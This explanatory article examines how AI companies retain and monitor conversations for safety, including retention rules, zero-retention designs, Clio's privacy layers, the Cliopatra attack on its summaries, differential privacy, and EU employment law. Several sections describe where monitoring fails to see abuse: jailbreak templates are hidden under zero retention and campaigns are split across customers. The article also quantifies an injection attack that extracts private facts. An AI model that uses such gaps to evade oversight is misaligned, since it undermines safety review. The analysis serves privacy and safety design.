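When businesses use OpenAI's models through an API, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic also deletes businesses' API text within 30 days by default, with some exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

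The most important exception is that Anthropic can keep the text of a chat for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven, if the company's classifiers flag the chat as breaking the rules. Anthropic applies the same periods to consumer accounts.

False alarms therefore harm users' privacy as well as their access. Suppose a platform handles a million harmless conversations a day, wrongly flags 0.05% of them and keeps everything it flags for two years. It would store another 500 harmless conversations each day and eventually hold about 365,000. Many would concern sensitive subjects, because classifiers tend to mistake those for harm. Deleting the text as soon as a reviewer clears the flag would prevent much of this build-up.

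Some business customers can get zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't store their prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI and Anthropic each require customers to get the company's approval for this. OpenAI also offers a weaker version, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but still allows product features to store it.

Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it can store text to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them and report them as US law requires.

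The rules for the most capable models changed several times in 2026. These are the main options for business customers:

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who at the AI company can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule of June 2026 | With Anthropic or the cloud host | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, for 30 days | Nobody, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
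| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | Nobody, unless the customer shares it |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted on OpenAI's systems | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier has flagged it | OpenAI's reviewers |

Under the June rule, Anthropic records every instance of human access in a log that reviewers can't alter. The log makes it easier to prove that a reviewer read something they shouldn't have, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

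Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, after notifying the customer in writing. This affects far fewer innocent people than storing everyone's text. However, retention starts only after OpenAI becomes suspicious, so earlier conversations are gone.

Consumers have fewer choices, although they may tell a chatbot the most private things. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's zero data retention has never applied to its consumer ChatGPT plans, including paid ones.

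### What zero retention hides

With zero retention, a platform can still block in real time, but it can't search past traffic for a new jailbreak. Analysts also can't check whether 40 medium scores from one account came from persistent attempts to get past a refusal or from a nurse asking about overdoses.

If someone works on a harmful project once a week for three months, even a 30-day store never contains more than five of the 13 sessions. A platform could keep a compact record for longer, such as a list of the components a user has obtained. That would reveal less than the full text, but it would be a lasting file on each user, and a mistaken entry could count against them for months.

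### Monitoring text that staff can't read

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contrasted OpenAI's test of Private Safety Processing with Anthropic's 30-day rule. By late November, Anthropic had released an early version of a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Commercial pressure probably played a part. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes an Anthropic report that predicted the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business.

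In Anthropic's system, the customer holds the encryption keys to the stored text. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the text. When the software flags something, both Anthropic and the customer get an alert, but Anthropic can't open the text. OpenAI likewise learns only the category and severity of a problem. It can use this information to decide on enforcement, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversation.

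These designs protect customers from curious or careless staff at the AI company, but they make some of the work in earlier sections harder:

- **Review.** Help Net Security observes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A bank can do this more easily than a company with ten employees. If the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse, the evidence goes to the suspects.
- **New jailbreaks.** A signal such as "cyber, high severity" doesn't contain the template, so the developer has nothing to replay or to train a classifier on. Software could run the replay test inside the customer's storage, but the customer would probably have to approve the release of any template it found.
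- **Linked accounts.** If software scans each customer's storage separately, a campaign spread across 50 customers may look minor in every one of them.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that better infrastructure can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali discusses technologies including confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation, which lets a customer check which software is running there. OpenAI is also testing a system that would hide prompts from the company even while the model is answering them. This would remove many reasons for employees to have access, but somebody still has to read the evidence in a disputed case, and the technology can only determine who does.

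### Clio's four privacy layers

Another approach is to let analysts see patterns without seeing conversations. Clio, which groups conversations by meaning, has four layers of protection when Anthropic uses it for research:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
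3. The model that describes each cluster has instructions to leave out private information as well.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. They also chose not to let Clio analyse conversations by location.

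Researchers tested Clio's privacy layers by running it on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and scoring each stage's output on a five-point privacy scale. A score of 1 or 2 meant the output contained private information. The share with these scores fell as the data passed through the layers, and none of the clusters that analysts would have seen contained private information.

The result is encouraging, but 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 clusters if clusters averaged 100 conversations each. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 clusters is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

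Layers also help less when they make the same mistakes, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's might.

### Why safety investigations drop two of the layers

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final audit. A minimum size hides small clusters regardless of what the accounts in them are doing. If the minimum were 50 accounts, for example, it would protect the privacy of 12 people discussing a rare disease, but it would also hide 12 accounts running a fraud.

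The final audit causes a similar problem. It might remove a cluster because its description names a small company, but an investigator needs that name if the accounts are all impersonating the company.

Investigators have to act on what they find, so they can trace the results of safety runs to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as a different version of Clio, whose results only a small number of authorised staff can see. Privacy in safety runs depends on this restricted access, while research runs rely mostly on output that is meant to be safe for any analyst to read.

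A platform could apply those controls in stages. An analyst might first see only a cluster's description, size and growth. They would have to record a reason before seeing the accounts, and get a colleague's approval before reading the conversations. The analyst would then probably not go past the first stage with the patients' cluster.

### Extracting private facts from summaries

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether the research version's protections could withstand a deliberate attack. They ran their own copy of Clio on real conversations from WildChat and added 100 invented medical chats as targets. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which disease the person had by adding conversations to the data and reading the cluster descriptions Clio produced.

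With Claude models running Clio, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of the targeted chats. A language model that guessed from the same three facts, without Clio's output, was right 22% of the time, so some of the attacker's correct answers could have been lucky guesses rather than leaks from Clio. In a stricter test, the attacker answered only when a description revealed the disease. It answered for 17% of the chats and was always correct. Other models protected the data less well, and one set-up revealed the disease in about 65% of the chats under the strict test.

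The first layer in the Claude set-up, a model that summarised the chats, often failed to remove private details. It left the disease in 49% of the summaries and the person's age in 22%. Its instructions listed names, locations and contact details as examples of private information but didn't mention illnesses. A longer list would probably help, although nobody can list every private fact in advance.

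The final audit did no better, flagging none of the 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease across all the set-ups. The auditing models gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. The reason given in their output was that an age, a gender and some symptoms don't identify anyone. That is true of each fact alone, but the combination can sometimes identify a person.

The attack became much less effective with more data. These results are for the Claude set-up when the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when certain:

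| Conversations analysed | Targets whose disease the attacker found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

Anthropic often runs Clio on far larger samples, so the risk to any one person may be lower still. The researchers used invented patients and never attacked the live system. But the answers were always correct even with 100,000 conversations, so the few people affected would have no real protection.

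Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026, it began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, and it published some of the cluster descriptions. An outside firm tested the system's privacy and couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't consider an attacker who both adds conversations and sees the results. Publishing descriptions makes such an attack easier because the attacker no longer needs access to Clio. Safety runs have fewer protections, but they would be harder for an outsider to exploit because Anthropic doesn't publish their results.

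### Differential privacy

Clio's layers depend on models recognising private information. Differential privacy instead adds randomness to a calculation, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. In its usual form, the guarantee for any possible result is:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

The same limit applies with the two data sets swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, one record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1.

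A platform that publishes the number of conversations in a cluster can add random noise to it with a standard deviation of about 1.4 ÷ ε, which is 14 conversations when ε = 0.1. A count of 10,000 would typically be off by 0.1%, which hardly matters, but a count of 12 could easily come out as 0 or 26.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. The system clusters conversations with a differentially private method, then uses noisy counts to choose keywords for each cluster. A language model writes the cluster's description from these keywords. A rare name or phrase is therefore unlikely to appear in the description, even if every model fails to identify it as private.

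Google has used Urania on conversations where people asked its Nano Banana tool to create or edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that evaluators of Urania preferred some of its summaries to ones made without differential privacy. But Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania loses substantial quality on other measures, such as how many topics it covers, even with weak privacy settings. Both findings can be true because a summary can describe the main subjects well while leaving out the small ones.

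Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. In the Claude set-up, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% with ε = 50 and 48% with ε = 25. The attacker could no longer tell a real disclosure from a random one. Kairouz is an author of both papers, so this isn't a fully independent comparison. The privacy settings were extremely weak. With ε = 25, the formula allows one record to make a result 72 billion times as likely, so the improvement came from the noise in practice rather than from a meaningful guarantee.

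Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user. For a user with ten conversations, ε is effectively ten times as large, so with ε = 1 the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. A platform that publishes usage reports should therefore limit how many conversations each user contributes, or use a method that protects all of a user's conversations together.

Differential privacy can't be used to flag individual accounts, because a useful alert depends heavily on one account's data and the guarantee rules that out. Small groups are nearly as hard to detect. With ε = 0.1, 12 conversations from a fraud ring can make any published result at most about 3.3 times as likely. Differential privacy is better suited to public reports and dashboards of broad trends, while investigations need restricted access to the original data.

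### What EU law requires of employers

When an employer looks into one employee's use of an AI assistant, it can't protect that person's privacy by reporting only totals with added noise, so legal limits matter more. In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers prompts, responses and risk scores that relate to an identifiable person.

The employer first needs a legal basis for monitoring. Consent rarely works, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. Most private employers rely instead on their "legitimate interests". They must have a genuine purpose, such as preventing leaks, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the employees' interests must not outweigh the employer's. If counting sensitive files would reveal the problem, it is hard to justify having managers read everyone's prompts.

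Several other duties affect how an employer designs the system:

- **Notice.** Employees must be able to find out what the employer collects, why, for how long and who receives it.
- **Limited use.** Data collected to prevent leaks can't simply be reused to rank employees by productivity.
- **Limited storage.** The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the employer has to justify its own. An eight-week baseline of file counts doesn't require eight weeks of conversations.
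- **Risk assessment.** The employer must assess the effects before it starts any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Systematic monitoring of staff usually qualifies.
- **Human decisions.** Employees have rights against decisions with serious effects that software makes alone. An automatic dismissal would clearly count, while a brief restriction on downloads might not.

Information about health, religion and trade-union membership has extra protection, and a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing it. This is a particular problem for AI assistants, because an employee may ask one about depression or how to organise a union. In 2020, Hamburg's data-protection regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million after managers at a service centre recorded employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The practice came to light when an error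 made the notes visible across the company for several hours.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind every EU country, has also limited workplace monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a company recorded an engineer's messages on a work account, including some to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using it privately. The court ruled in 2017 that Romania had failed to protect his private life, partly because the national courts hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be. Even if an employer bans personal use, there are therefore limits on its right to read what employees write.

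Countries can add their own rules. In Germany, works councils, which represent staff, have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed. If the employer had logged their prompts, it would probably have needed the council's agreement.

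Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour are high-risk, and this could include systems that score employees for insider risk. Employers who use a high-risk system have duties that include assigning trained people to oversee it and informing workers and their representatives before using it.

For the salesperson who asked about salaries, an employer could meet many of these requirements with a narrow investigation. The system would count the sensitive files each employee retrieved and hide employees' names until a count passed the threshold. A reviewer from outside the salesperson's team would then open only the exchanges that retrieved pay data. Before reading anything else, the reviewer would ask whether the salesperson had started a new project.
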